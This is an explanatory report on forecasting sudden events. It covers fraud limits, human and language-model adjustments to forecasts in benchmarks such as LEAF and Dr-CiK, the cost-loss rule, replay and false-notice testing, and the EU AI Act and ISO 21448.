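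Spending limits on new accounts reduce losses even from schemes nobody has imagined. Suppose 10,000 people open accounts in a month, 50 of them are fraudsters, and each fraudster could take $2,000 before the first dispute arrives. A limit of $200 cuts the possible loss from $100,000 to $10,000. If 4 per cent of the honest customers want to spend more than $200, the limit also blocks purchases by about 400 of them, or eight honest customers for every fraudster.

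*Anomaly detection*, which flags payments that differ from the usual pattern, needs no labels either, but most unusual payments are honest. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of fraudulent payments and 1 per cent of honest ones. If 300 of 160,000 payments are fraudulent, it flags 240 frauds and about 1,600 honest payments, so 87 per cent of the payments it flags are honest.

eBay's figures show how the price rises as a company tries to catch more fraud. The table is based on tests with payments from April to July 2026.

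| Share of fraud value caught | Honest share of blocked value, existing model | Honest share of blocked value, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 45% |
| 85% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 70% | 64% |

Even with the better model, catching 90 per cent of the fraud means that almost two-thirds of the money blocked belongs to honest customers. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a missed fraud costs compared with a wrongful refusal.

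A company can reduce the drawbacks of its precautions by making them temporary. If it lifts the limit on a new account after ten ordinary purchases, a patient fraudster can make those purchases first. A 90-day limit is harder to get around, and by the time it ends, at Ant's rate of reporting, 94 per cent of the disputes over the first day's payments would have arrived.

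## Do forecasts improve when the model is told about coming events?

Companies have long relied on people to correct statistical forecasts for events that the software doesn't account for. Language models can now read the news and make such corrections too. Both people and models can improve a forecast a great deal, but both also worsen forecasts that they should have left alone.

### The broken leg

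The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that a broken leg justifies the exception because people can establish it very accurately and it strongly predicts that someone will stay at home.

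Meehl warned that psychologists rarely have information about a patient as clear as a broken leg, so they should rarely overrule a sound formula. Suppose a formula is right on 90 evenings out of 100, and broken legs explain two of its ten mistakes. Correcting those two raises the score to 92. If the observer also overrules the formula on 12 other evenings for reasons unrelated to the outcome, about 11 correct predictions become wrong and one wrong prediction becomes right. The score then drops to 82, compared with 90 for the formula alone.

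In his 1996 preface to the book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reports that informal judgement was more accurate than statistical methods in no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies. This result is not evidence against the broken-leg exception, because such cases are too rare to affect an average much.

### Manual changes to company forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts and their outcomes from three manufacturers and a retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast that staff could change, for example because of a coming promotion.

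Staff changed only about 12,500 of the forecasts, and the findings come from those. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind the study, reports that 84 per cent of the forecasts came from the retailer, whose staff changed only 8 to 14 per cent of them. The manufacturers changed 61 to 92 per cent of theirs.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the manufacturers' changes to forecasts cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes helped most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take courage, so people make them only when they have reliable information about an event. Many small changes were just tweaks, or reactions to random movements in a sales graph.

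Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. If the manufacturers' staff had made only downward changes, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. For example, staff might raise the software's sales forecast from 600 to 650, and the company might then sell 580. Fildes and Goodwin checked whether staff had expected the effects of promotions too early, but found no evidence of this. They think the most likely explanation is optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

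Percentage errors make forecasts that are too high look worse than they are. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 has an error of 200 per cent, while even a forecast of zero has an error of only 100 per cent. But the share of changes in the wrong direction doesn't depend on how the size of the error is measured, so the use of percentage errors can't explain all of the difference.

The retailer's results looked much worse, because upward changes raised the error from 32 to 65 per cent. But its staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is more than the shop expects to sell, so it was unfair to compare their figures with actual sales.

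None of the four companies kept an effective record of why staff changed each forecast, so the study can't separate changes made for a known event from changes made on a hunch. This means it doesn't directly measure the value of advance notice. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that come closer to measuring it. In those experiments, people's changes tended to help when they had reliable information about an event and random variation didn't hide its effect.

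### Forecasting the same history twice

Researchers use a paired test to find out whether a language model benefits from information about events. The model forecasts a series from its past values alone, then forecasts the same period from the same values and a text about the events. If nothing else differs, any change in the error comes from the text.

In *World2TS*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on one series from each of six fields, including electricity demand, pedestrian counts and Covid-19. An AI agent searched the web for events that might have affected the series, such as storms and policy changes, and people reviewed what it found. The models received only events dated before the forecast began. The team tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and CastFSR-Zero, a system that adjusts a numerical model's forecast.

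The text reduced the error in 49 of 54 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they come from 18 pairs of system and series, each scored on three measures of error. On electricity demand, the text cut the average error by 18 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 20 per cent for DeepSeek. But PatchTST, a neural network trained on the electricity series without any text, had 29 per cent less error than the best system with text.

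Telling the model about events can improve or worsen its forecasts, as two cases show. In the first, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had switched from daily to weekly Covid-19 reports. From the numbers alone, the model could not interpret a run of days near zero, and it smoothed away the next Friday's peak. When it was also told about the switch, it used the one week of data since then as a template, and its error fell by 96.7 per cent. In the second case, the model was told that a storm had caused power cuts and lowered electricity demand. It assumed that the power cuts would continue, although they had already ended, and its error rose by 93.1 per cent.

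In World2TS, the models that received text about events also received a description of the series and different instructions, so some of the improvement may come from knowing that the numbers are electricity demand. Every event came before the forecast, so the texts mostly helped the models interpret recent data. The text about the switch to weekly reports is an exception, because it also shows when future figures will appear.

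### Direction and size

To anticipate an event, a system has to learn that the event is coming, know whether it will raise or lower the quantity being forecast, and estimate by how much. Misjudging the size can cancel the benefit of getting the first two right. Suppose a match will slow traffic on the ring road from 50 to 40 km/h. A system that ignores the match forecasts 50 and is wrong by 10. Any forecast between 30 and 50 has a smaller error, but a forecast of 20 has a larger one. In general, an adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the true effect. If the effect is already over, as in the storm case, any adjustment for it makes the forecast worse.

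*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of direction and size separately. An AI agent searched the web for news published before each forecast, and two other agents had to agree that each item was genuine and correctly dated. Models chose between three outcomes in the direction test, such as a rise, a fall or little change, and forecast exact values in the size test. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and for Chronos-2, a numerical model that can't read text.

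| Forecast | Claude without news | Claude with news | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of weather, 3 days ahead (share correct) | 46% | 69% | – |
| Direction of electricity demand, 3 days ahead (share correct) | 51% | 65% | – |
| Direction of large companies' shares, 1 day ahead (share correct) | 40% | 39% | – |
| Hourly weather over 3 days (error) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Hourly electricity demand over 3 days (error) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

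Of the five language models, only Claude beat Chronos-2 on these hourly forecasts. The other four improved with news but still did worse than Chronos-2, which had none. On daily highs and lows, almost all the language models beat Chronos-2 once they had news. For exact share prices, repeating the last price was more accurate than any model.

News improved the commercial models' direction forecasts by an average of 30 per cent in relative terms, but a large relative gain can still leave a model less accurate than random guessing. On six-month share trends, Grok 4.20 went from 6 to 27 per cent correct, still below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

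The agent that collected the news also labelled each item with the direction it should push the series and the reason why. Tan and colleagues removed these labels before the test. Experts agreed with 90 per cent of the directions but only 17 per cent of the explanations, which often relied on unsupported links between broad news and a particular product. The gap suggests that a language model can get the direction right even when it can't correctly explain how an event affects the series, which makes its estimate of the size of the effect hard to trust.

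GIFT-Eval-CTX tests how well models forecast when they don't have to estimate the size of an event's effect. Liu and colleagues at Salesforce used AI agents to summarise the actual future values, including the overall trend and range, and the start, end and size of each unusual movement. In the table, 1 is the error of a simple forecast that repeats the last seasonal pattern.

| Model | History only | History and summary |
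|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (numerical model) | 0.78 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| MoiraiAgent | – | 0.50 |

Giving the models a summary of the future cut GPT's error by 41 per cent and Claude's by 30 per cent. Even with the summary, Claude only matched a numerical model that had no information about the future.

Part of the problem was that the language models had trouble writing out the numbers. GPT's forecast matched every stated size, within a small tolerance, in 82 per cent of cases, and Claude's in 41 per cent. In medium-length forecasts, Claude returned the right number of values only 2 per cent of the time. MoiraiAgent, which uses GPT and code to edit a numerical model's forecast, matched every size in 93 per cent of cases and always returned the right number of values.

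Some effects were also easier to apply than others. Details of the unusual movements cut the error by about two-thirds when the future contained a lasting shift in level, like the one caused by the lost lane on the ring road, but by only 6 to 9 per cent when it contained a change in a repeating pattern, such as a rush hour that moves later.

Ashok and colleagues found a similar weakness by asking models to explain an event's effect before forecasting it. In 75 per cent of tasks, the best models explained the effect correctly and at least halved the error in the affected period. In some others, even leading models explained the effect correctly but failed to apply it to the numbers, a failure the team calls the "Execution Gap". Larger models made far fewer mistakes in explaining effects, but the gap remained.

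### Finding out about the event

All of these tests give the forecasting model information that another system or person has already selected. In the 279 tasks of *Dr-CiK*, an AI agent has to find that information among 10,342 documents and pass it to a forecasting model.

About two-thirds of the documents are distractors written to produce a wrong forecast. In the stadium example, they might include last season's fixture list, a report on a match in another town, or a false claim that the ring road always jams on Mondays. An agent can reject each one by checking its date, its subject or the speed records. The agents' most common mistake was accepting documents that contradicted the past values of the series.

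Codex, OpenAI's agent, found 28 per cent of the relevant facts, while the other four agents found between 3 and 4 per cent. Codex retrieved about half of the documents that contained relevant facts, but often missed those facts. The table shows how the results affected forecasts by a small Gemini model.

| Information given to the forecasting model | Error |
|---|---|
| Past values only | 0.34 |
| Past values and the relevant context | 0.25 |
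| Past values and Codex's findings | 0.34 |
| Past values and another agent's findings | 0.57 to 0.65 |

The relevant context cut the error by about a quarter. Codex's findings made almost no difference, and the other agents' findings made the forecasts much worse than they were with no information. MoiraiAgent used the same findings a little better, and its error fell from 0.36 to 0.32 with Codex's findings.

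In the 80 tasks written by experts, Codex found 26 per cent of the facts that explained past values, but only 16 per cent of those about coming events, such as planned maintenance. An agent that notices a strange dip in past data can search for its cause, but the data contain no such clue to an event that hasn't happened yet.

*Dr-CiK* describes its results as a likely upper bound on performance in real use, because its documents don't include the conflicting and unreliable sources found on the open web. Some deployed systems could still do better, because a company's own files may contain far fewer documents designed to mislead than the paper's collection does, and an operator who knows which events matter can connect the software to the right calendar without any search.

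### How models combine text and numbers

The simplest method is to give a language model the past values and the text in one prompt and have it produce the forecast. Ashok and colleagues also tried a method similar to how people at a company adjust forecasts by hand, in which a numerical model makes the first forecast and the language model changes only the parts that the text affects. On the ring road, the language model would keep the forecast speeds for the afternoon and lower those after ten.

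This method gave the best results for 13 of 17 language models and improved on the simple method by up to 50 per cent. Weaker models gained the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model with the simple method, did slightly worse with corrections. Another method added one solved example of the same kind of task to the prompt. This cut GPT-4o's error by 48 per cent but didn't reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It also requires a past event of the same kind, so it can't be used the first time a kind of event occurs.

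Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBraid*, joined a language model and a numerical forecasting model into one system and trained them together. Layers between the two let each use information from the other. The system can make one forecast from the past values alone and another from the values and the text, then combine them:

final forecast = (1 − λ) × forecast without text + λ × forecast with text

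Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the text counts. If the forecast is 50 km/h without the text and 20 km/h with it, a λ of 0.3 gives 41 km/h.

The best weight for the text depended on how closely the text matched the series. More weight usually helped with economic, farming and energy data, where the reports discussed the quantity itself or something that directly drives it. It didn't help with monthly US disaster grants. Those reports covered past disasters and grant rules, which don't show when the next disaster will come.

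For its main tests on these data, the team set λ to 0.3 in every field. A low weight limits the damage from irrelevant text, but it also reduces the effect of decisive facts. If a cash machine usually has 100 withdrawals a day and a notice says it will be closed tomorrow, the right forecast is zero, but a system with λ at 0.3 forecasts 70. To handle such a notice properly, a system has to judge each text separately.

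There is some evidence that language models can judge how predictable a share is. In LEAF, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each share's predictability on a five-level scale, and its direction forecasts were more accurate at the higher levels. Following an instruction about the future is still difficult, however. In one of TimeBraid's tests, each history has several possible futures, and the text describes one of them. The system's forecast was closest to the described future 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance and 60 per cent for GPT-4o.

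### Hindsight in the tests

A test can exaggerate how much text improves forecasts if the text reveals the outcome, if researchers keep only the cases where text is likely to help, or if the model's training data included the outcome.

| Test | Source of the text | Cases kept | Could the model have seen the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World2TS | Web searches made years after many of the events | Those with a recorded event shortly before the forecast | Yes, many series are old and public |
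| LEAF | News published before the forecast, with some errors | Recent periods in fields that react to news | Unlikely, since the outcomes came after training |
| GIFT-Eval-CTX | The outcome itself | Those that leading numerical models forecast badly | Possibly, since the series are public |
| *Dr-CiK* | Documents written to fit each task | Those where the context matters | Less likely, because the team changed names and dates |

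Even a careful search for old news can bring in information from after the forecast date. A page dated Monday may include an update from Thursday, and an article about last week's storm may mention how long the power cuts lasted. Tan and colleagues had 47 experts check 500 cases from LEAF. Without the fact-checking agents, 8.6 per cent contained such information. With them, 1.6 per cent did, and most of those were off by only one day.

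A rate of 1.6 per cent may still matter, depending on whether it applies to news items or forecasting tasks. Tan and colleagues give it per item in one place and per task in another. If it is per item, a forecast that uses 20 unrelated items has a 28 per cent chance of including at least one that contains hindsight.

World2TS has a less obvious form of the problem. Its software proposed public holidays as events only if the series had changed near those dates, so holidays without a visible effect were less likely to enter the data. In real use, nobody can filter holidays this way in advance.

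Testing on difficult cases is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can use text at all, but it doesn't show how much text would help from day to day. Suppose a forecast has an error of 5 on 80 ordinary days and 50 on 20 difficult ones, and text cuts the error on difficult days to 30. A test on the difficult days alone shows a 40 per cent improvement. Over all 100 days, the average error falls from 14 to 10, or 29 per cent. If the text also prompts needless changes that raise the error on ordinary days from 5 to 10, the average returns to 14. The small manual changes at the manufacturers were also often needless.

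A model's memory of its training data can also have a large effect. In predicting share trends, LEAF's models performed 147 per cent better for January 2023 to June 2024, before their training ended, than for later periods. Some of this difference may be because those months were easier to predict. A paired test doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because a description of the series can help a model recognise it and recall what happened next.

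### World knowledge or supplied facts?

These results may mean that training on a huge range of text gives a language model knowledge that a system's own records lack. The hypothetical town has never had a road charge, but the model's training text probably covers the charges in London and Stockholm. LEAF is the best evidence for this view, because its outcomes occurred after the models were trained and the news came from an automated search. The models also had to infer how each news item would affect the forecast.

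The other interpretation is that the tests mostly measure how well models use facts that someone else has supplied. This is clearly true of GIFT-Eval-CTX, which Liu and colleagues say doesn't test whether a model can find or check information about the future. The *Dr-CiK* results also support this interpretation, since most of the benefit disappeared when agents had to find the facts. It may even apply to part of LEAF, because news about the coming weather presumably includes official forecasts by meteorologists, which a model could repeat.

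There is fairly good evidence that models can use world knowledge to predict the direction of an event's effect, but weak evidence that they can predict its size. WhatIf-Bench can't test this, because the model isn't told what the numbers describe. A better test would give the same model three versions of a text. The first would say only that a match ends at ten, the second would add that traffic will slow down, and the third would add that it will slow to 10 km/h. If the first version brought most of the improvement, the model must have inferred the effect itself. Real advance notice usually resembles the first version. A fixture list, for example, doesn't include traffic speeds.

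## What must a deployed system know about the future, and how can that be checked?

A fixture list helps a routing system only if it arrives in time and the software can turn it into a traffic forecast. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) sets out six such conditions for foreseeing a *break*, a sudden shift in the usual level of the thing being forecast. The table applies them to the hypothetical town's first road charge and to the paper's own example, the earthquake that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

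| Condition | Road charge starting on Monday | Sumatra earthquake of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| The break is predictable | Yes, the council has voted for it | In principle, because stress builds up along a fault, but the timing is very uncertain |
| Relevant information exists | Yes, in the council's order and other towns' records | Not at the time |
| The forecaster has it in time | Only if someone sends it to the system | No |
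| The model uses it | Not if car speeds are the only input | No |
| There is a workable way to choose a model | Partly, by borrowing from towns that have a charge | No |
| The forecast is accurate enough to use, with a reliable margin of error | Probably for the direction, doubtful for the size | No |

Advance information about the road charge is available, although the operator may still fail to use it, whereas no such information was available about the earthquake.

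An event can surprise one person and not another. After the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, detectors like those in the Pacific could have given more distant coasts some warning of the wave, but the Indian Ocean had none. Castle and colleagues also note that a Maori on the shore of New Zealand in October 1769 could not have predicted Captain Cook's arrival, although an observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have. Similarly, a lorry that overturns on the ring road surprises the drivers behind it, but a police report can warn drivers who are still twenty minutes away.

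If a forecaster can't foresee a break, Castle and colleagues recommend trying to forecast its course once it has begun. If that fails too, the forecaster needs a robust method, such as intercept correction, that stops the same error from recurring. They admit they have no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting an economic break in advance. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, for instance, risky mortgage lending was visible, but the scale of the loans that banks kept off their balance sheets became known only later.

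### Knowledge that the records lack

Castle and colleagues distinguish information about the regular forces behind a series from information about the causes of sudden shifts, which may come from law, politics, technology or geology. British demand for money depended on prices, incomes and the interest that people gave up by holding it. Then the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on money that customers could withdraw at once, and demand shifted. An economist would have had to read the law to find the cause, because even perfect data on prices and incomes would not have shown it.

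Deployed systems may need several kinds of outside knowledge.

| Knowledge | Possible source | How it goes wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated events | Fixture lists, promotion plans, holiday calendars | The date moves, or the list omits the event that matters | Move an event in a test copy and see whether the decision moves too |
| Official notices | Road authorities, police, power companies | The notice is late or false, or nobody withdraws it | Compare the times on past notices with the times of the events |
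| The meaning of a missing or unusual signal | Staff who know how the data arise | The software treats an evacuated street as a clear one | Delete a district's data and see what the system recommends there |
| The limits of tested conditions | Test records | The system leaves those conditions without detecting it | Present a case from outside them and see whether the fallback starts |
| The effect of the system's own actions at scale | Simulations, trials across whole cities | Advice that suits one driver jams a road when thousands follow it | Simulate every user receiving the advice at once |
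| Opponents' incentives | Investigators, reviews of possible abuse before a launch | Opponents switch to another method | Pay testers to get round the new defence and let them adapt |

When no phones are reporting from a street, a traffic database should record "no data". Recording the usual speed or a speed of zero would hide the possibility that police have cleared the street.

Engineers call the limits of a driverless car's tested conditions its *operational design domain*. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines this as the specific conditions in which a driving system should work (ISO, 2022). These can include the place, time and weather, and the system's own state, such as its speed or computing power. An operator could therefore add a limit on how long remote staff take to reply. If replies normally take ten seconds and now take two minutes, the car is outside its tested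 conditions, even on a familiar street in good weather.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

An operator who knows that an event may happen still has to decide whether to act. Suppose storms sometimes flood an underpass in the town. Closing it for an evening costs drivers £2,000 in lost time. If it floods while open, the flood does £100,000 of damage that closing would have prevented. If the probability of a flood is p, leaving the underpass open costs p × £100,000 on average. The town should therefore close it when p is above 2 per cent, because the average cost of leaving it open is then more than £2,000.

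In general, a precaution that costs C is worth taking against an avoidable loss L when

p > C / L

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather-forecasting model, describes this *cost-loss rule* and cites work on it from as early as 1952. The operator pays C whenever it takes the precaution, whether or not the event happens. L includes only the harm that the precaution would prevent, so it excludes damage to the underpass's pumps, which a flood ruins either way.

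Suppose the town has 20 stormy evenings a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of a flood, and no chance of a flood on the other 345 evenings.

| Policy | Evenings closed | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Never close | 0 | £200,000 |
| Close every evening | 365 | £730,000 |
| Close on stormy evenings | 20 | £40,000 |
| Close only when a flood will happen | 2 | £4,000 |

A system with no weather forecast has to use the average probability, 2 in 365 (about 0.5 per cent). That is below the threshold, so the system never closes the underpass. The storm forecast saves £160,000, which is 82 per cent of the £196,000 that a perfect forecast would save. Forecasters call this share the *relative economic value*.

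Published values can be higher than those an operator will achieve. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), for example, reports the value at the best probability threshold tested. A road authority that must choose its threshold before the winter may choose a worse one.

The rule also assumes that people respond to every warning. On average, 18 of the 20 closures in the example are unnecessary, and drivers may start to go round the barrier. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith apply the same terms to the fable, where the villagers lose C whenever they run to the hillside and L if they stay at home and the wolf comes. They suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. An operator whose users behave like the villagers may do better with a threshold higher than C/L, because each false alarm makes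 users less likely to act on the next warning.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

There may be no usable value of p for an event that has never happened before. Suppose the underpass opened 200 evenings ago and has never flooded. By the rule of three, the chance of a flood on an evening like those is between zero and about 1.5 per cent. That whole range is below the 2 per cent threshold, so the town can leave the underpass open. But if a flood could drown someone and the town values the loss at £2 million, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, and the town can't tell from its records whether the true probability is above or below it. For an event that nobody has thought of, there is no figure for C or L either.

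Even with a good estimate of p, minimising the average cost can be the wrong aim. Teaching notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a small chance of a catastrophe may not exceed the cost-loss ratio, even though the event could bankrupt the client. A company that goes bankrupt in the third year doesn't benefit from a low average cost over a hundred years.

One response is to plan for the worst case, which is more practical for limiting the size of a loss than as the only basis for a decision. If the town considered only the worst outcome, it would have to close the underpass every evening, because losing £2,000 is always better than losing £2 million. The routing system could use worst-case planning to set a limit, such as sending no more than 50 cars an hour down a street from which it has no recent data. Setting this limit doesn't require an estimate of p, but someone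 still has to judge how bad the worst case is, and drivers lose time whenever the street is fine.

Operators can also prefer actions they can undo. Suppose closing the underpass for ten minutes costs £100, and in that time someone can look at a camera. For a £100,000 loss, the threshold for this brief closure is 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, so even a weak warning can justify it. This works only if the check is quick and reliable, and if the operator acts before any irreversible harm, such as a drowning, occurs.

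*Staged release* means giving a new system to a few users first and adding more if nothing goes wrong. This limits early losses and produces the first records of the system's mistakes. But 30 days without an incident are compatible with a daily risk of almost 10 per cent. A small trial also can't reveal failures that appear only at scale, such as the overloading of Waymo's remote staff by its robotaxis during the San Francisco blackout.

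Limiting the loss is the safest of these answers when the harm would be permanent, because it doesn't depend on detecting the problem first. For a smaller mistake, such as a slow route, an action the operator can reverse will usually harm users less.

### Replaying the past

To test whether a system anticipates events, an operator can replay past ones, giving the system only what was known at the time:

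1. For each notice, speed reading or other record, find the time when it reached the operator, which may be long after the time it describes.
2. Run the system through the day and release each record at its arrival time.
3. Run the same day again without the advance notices.
4. Compare the moments at which the system's decisions changed.

Suppose the council closed a road at 10 p.m. and sent notice at noon. In a replay that includes the notice, the system starts rerouting drivers at 9:55. Without the notice, it starts at 10:12, after cars have queued at the barrier, so the notice lets it act 17 minutes earlier. The replay should also include ordinary days and cancelled events, or a system that diverts traffic every evening will get a perfect score.

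Many archives keep only the latest version of a notice, so a replay can include information that wasn't available at the time. Tests of language models on old news can have the same problem. Later research can also introduce hindsight. According to Castle and colleagues, researchers showed two years after the 2004 earthquake that the stress in that part of the fault had been measurable, but nobody had those measurements in time.

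A successful precaution can make a correct forecast look wrong. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who has the brakes repaired and soon afterwards avoids a crash by making an emergency stop. The lack of a crash doesn't mean the repair was unnecessary. Testers can check such forecasts on comparable days when nobody acted, as with Google's alternating versions of Maps. Replaying recorded data can't show how drivers would have responded to different advice.

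### Withholding a whole kind of event

Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they held out from training. If the town has records of 20 match evenings and holds out a random fifth of all evenings, about 16 match evenings remain in the training data. The test then measures how well the model handles a kind of event it has already seen.

To imitate a first occurrence, the developers have to remove all 20 matches from the training data, then give the system the fixture list and test it on those evenings. They may also have to remove concerts at the stadium, because a concert crowd leaves in much the same way. Sun and colleagues used this method on a weather model, removing strong cyclones from its training data, and found a failure that ordinary accuracy scores did not show.

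A system can pass such a test by using knowledge from elsewhere to forecast a jam of roughly the right size, or by detecting that the evening is unlike any in its records and switching to its fallback. It fails if it confidently forecasts an empty road.

Success on football matches is weak evidence that a system will handle floods, so developers should withhold several kinds of event from development, one at a time, and test the system on each. They should also avoid repeatedly adjusting the system to pass a test, because a kind of event that has guided the design is no longer new to the system. Nobody can remove every mention of football from a large language model's training text, but testers can use events that took place after training ended or invent one, such as a lantern procession with its own route and rules.

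### Injecting false notices

A system that obeys every notice will pass a replay in which every notice was true. Testers should therefore add false notices, such as one that reports an open road as closed, one that gives the wrong date for a real closure, or an old one that nobody withdrew. They then have to count both the false notices the system accepted and the true ones it rejected.

The cost-loss rule can determine when a system should accept a notice, with p as the probability that the notice is true. If avoiding a road adds five minutes to a journey and finding it closed adds ten, the system should accept a notice of roadworks that is more likely true than false. In an evacuation, the detour still adds five minutes, but driving into a fire could kill someone, so the system should accept a notice with even a 1 per cent chance of being true.

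The test should continue after the system has accepted a false notice, because recovery time matters too. After a false closure like the one on the A9, for example, testers could measure how long an app takes to show the road as open again.

### Loading the fallback

ISO 21448 uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car enters to reduce risk when it can't complete a trip. The definition concerns a single vehicle, so checking for the trouble that many stopped cars can cause together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout, requires a separate test.

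The same problem can arise in a bank that sends unfamiliar payments to staff for review. Suppose the team can check 60 payments an hour and normally receives 30. If a phone update makes 600 legitimate payments look unfamiliar at once, the last customer waits ten hours. If the bank has a second fallback that approves payments below £50, and 500 of the 600 are that small, the wait falls to one hour and 40 minutes, but some small frauds get through.

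A load test raises the number of simultaneous cases until the fallback stops working properly, and records that number. The operator can then compare it with the number it would expect on the worst day it can imagine. The test should also remove whatever the event would remove, because extra capacity won't help if the fallback depends on something that has failed. For example, a blackout can cut off mobile networks, and a snowstorm can keep staff at home on their busiest day.

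Operators also need to decide in advance what happens to pending cases, who can suspend the service, and how the system returns to normal. Without a plan for the return, hundreds of stopped cars might all start moving towards the same junction.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of that part of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must reduce those risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance. The duty covers only risks that better design or technical information could reasonably reduce. The European Commission's *Recital 65* adds that these include risks from the system's interaction with its environment.

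The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release and throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Article 9 then requires them to evaluate any further risks that the data reveal. This monitoring relies on people reacting to observed data, so it can't prevent the first harm.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. Article 72 has little practical effect yet, because it is meant to check compliance with requirements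 that haven't yet taken effect.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies may even keep selling new units of the same model, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary. This rule is poorly suited to unrecorded shifts, because a system whose design stays the same can become dangerous when the world changes, and it would still be exempt.

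The Act also leaves out many systems that learn from telemetry. It doesn't list a shop's demand forecasts as high-risk, and its entry on credit scoring excludes software for detecting financial fraud. Separate vehicle laws cover cars and are to include similar requirements later.

### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, for example because its designers never considered an unusual road sign. It also covers help from remote staff where that can affect safety. ISO says the standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so it is little use against opponents who adapt.

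Its treatment of unknown events goes further than Article 9's. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a manufacturer must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Nobody can list those scenarios, so the recommended methods include exploring real roads and testing a fleet for a long time. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars after release.

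The standard's example is an automatic emergency braking system that might also brake for no reason. The standard sets the limit for unwanted braking at the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions. If that rate were one per million kilometres, three million kilometres without an incident would be enough, by the rule of three, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system is within the limit.

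The same method becomes impractical for rarer and more serious harm. If the limit is one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres, the manufacturer must drive 600 million kilometres without one. A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would take 60 years. Betschinske and colleagues examined ways to reduce the distance and found that all had substantial shortcomings, and that no alternative could fully replace driving on real roads.

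A blackout that stops hundreds of cars also violates the rule's assumption that incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate. Sixty years of ordinary driving might include very few citywide blackouts, and a fleet of a hundred cars might be too small to cause trouble during any of them.

### Paperwork and speculation

One objection to duties to foresee risks is that they reward good writing. A company can list 500 risks, describe a measure against each and change nothing on the road. Such duties can also reward speculation, because people can imagine endless events, and working on an unlikely one takes time away from fixing a broken closure feed.

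New international rules for driverless cars partly support the objection. A UN body adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they are due to take effect in January 2027 (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the driving system, and must show that their test environments are credible (UN News, 2026). According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on safety management, a written safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

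Regulators can't write a fixed test for an event nobody has thought of, and manufacturers can design a car to pass any test they know in advance. A duty to manage risks can at least cover events that aren't on a regulator's list, though it doesn't have to cover everything imaginable. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the Act's requirements to how severe and how uncertain a risk is. A company could then run a full exercise for a citywide power cut and ignore meteor strikes.

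A document is useful for checking a system only if it contains a claim that a test could prove wrong. An afternoon's exercise could disprove the claim that "staff will answer 95 per cent of requests within one minute when every traffic signal in the city is dark", but "remote staff can support the fleet in a major outage" is too vague to test. Article 9 helps by requiring thresholds to be set before the test, but the provider chooses them, and a cautious lawyer will choose ones that are easy to meet. An outside examiner could make the test harder to prepare for by choosing which kind of event to withhold and which false notices to inject, and telling the company only on the day.
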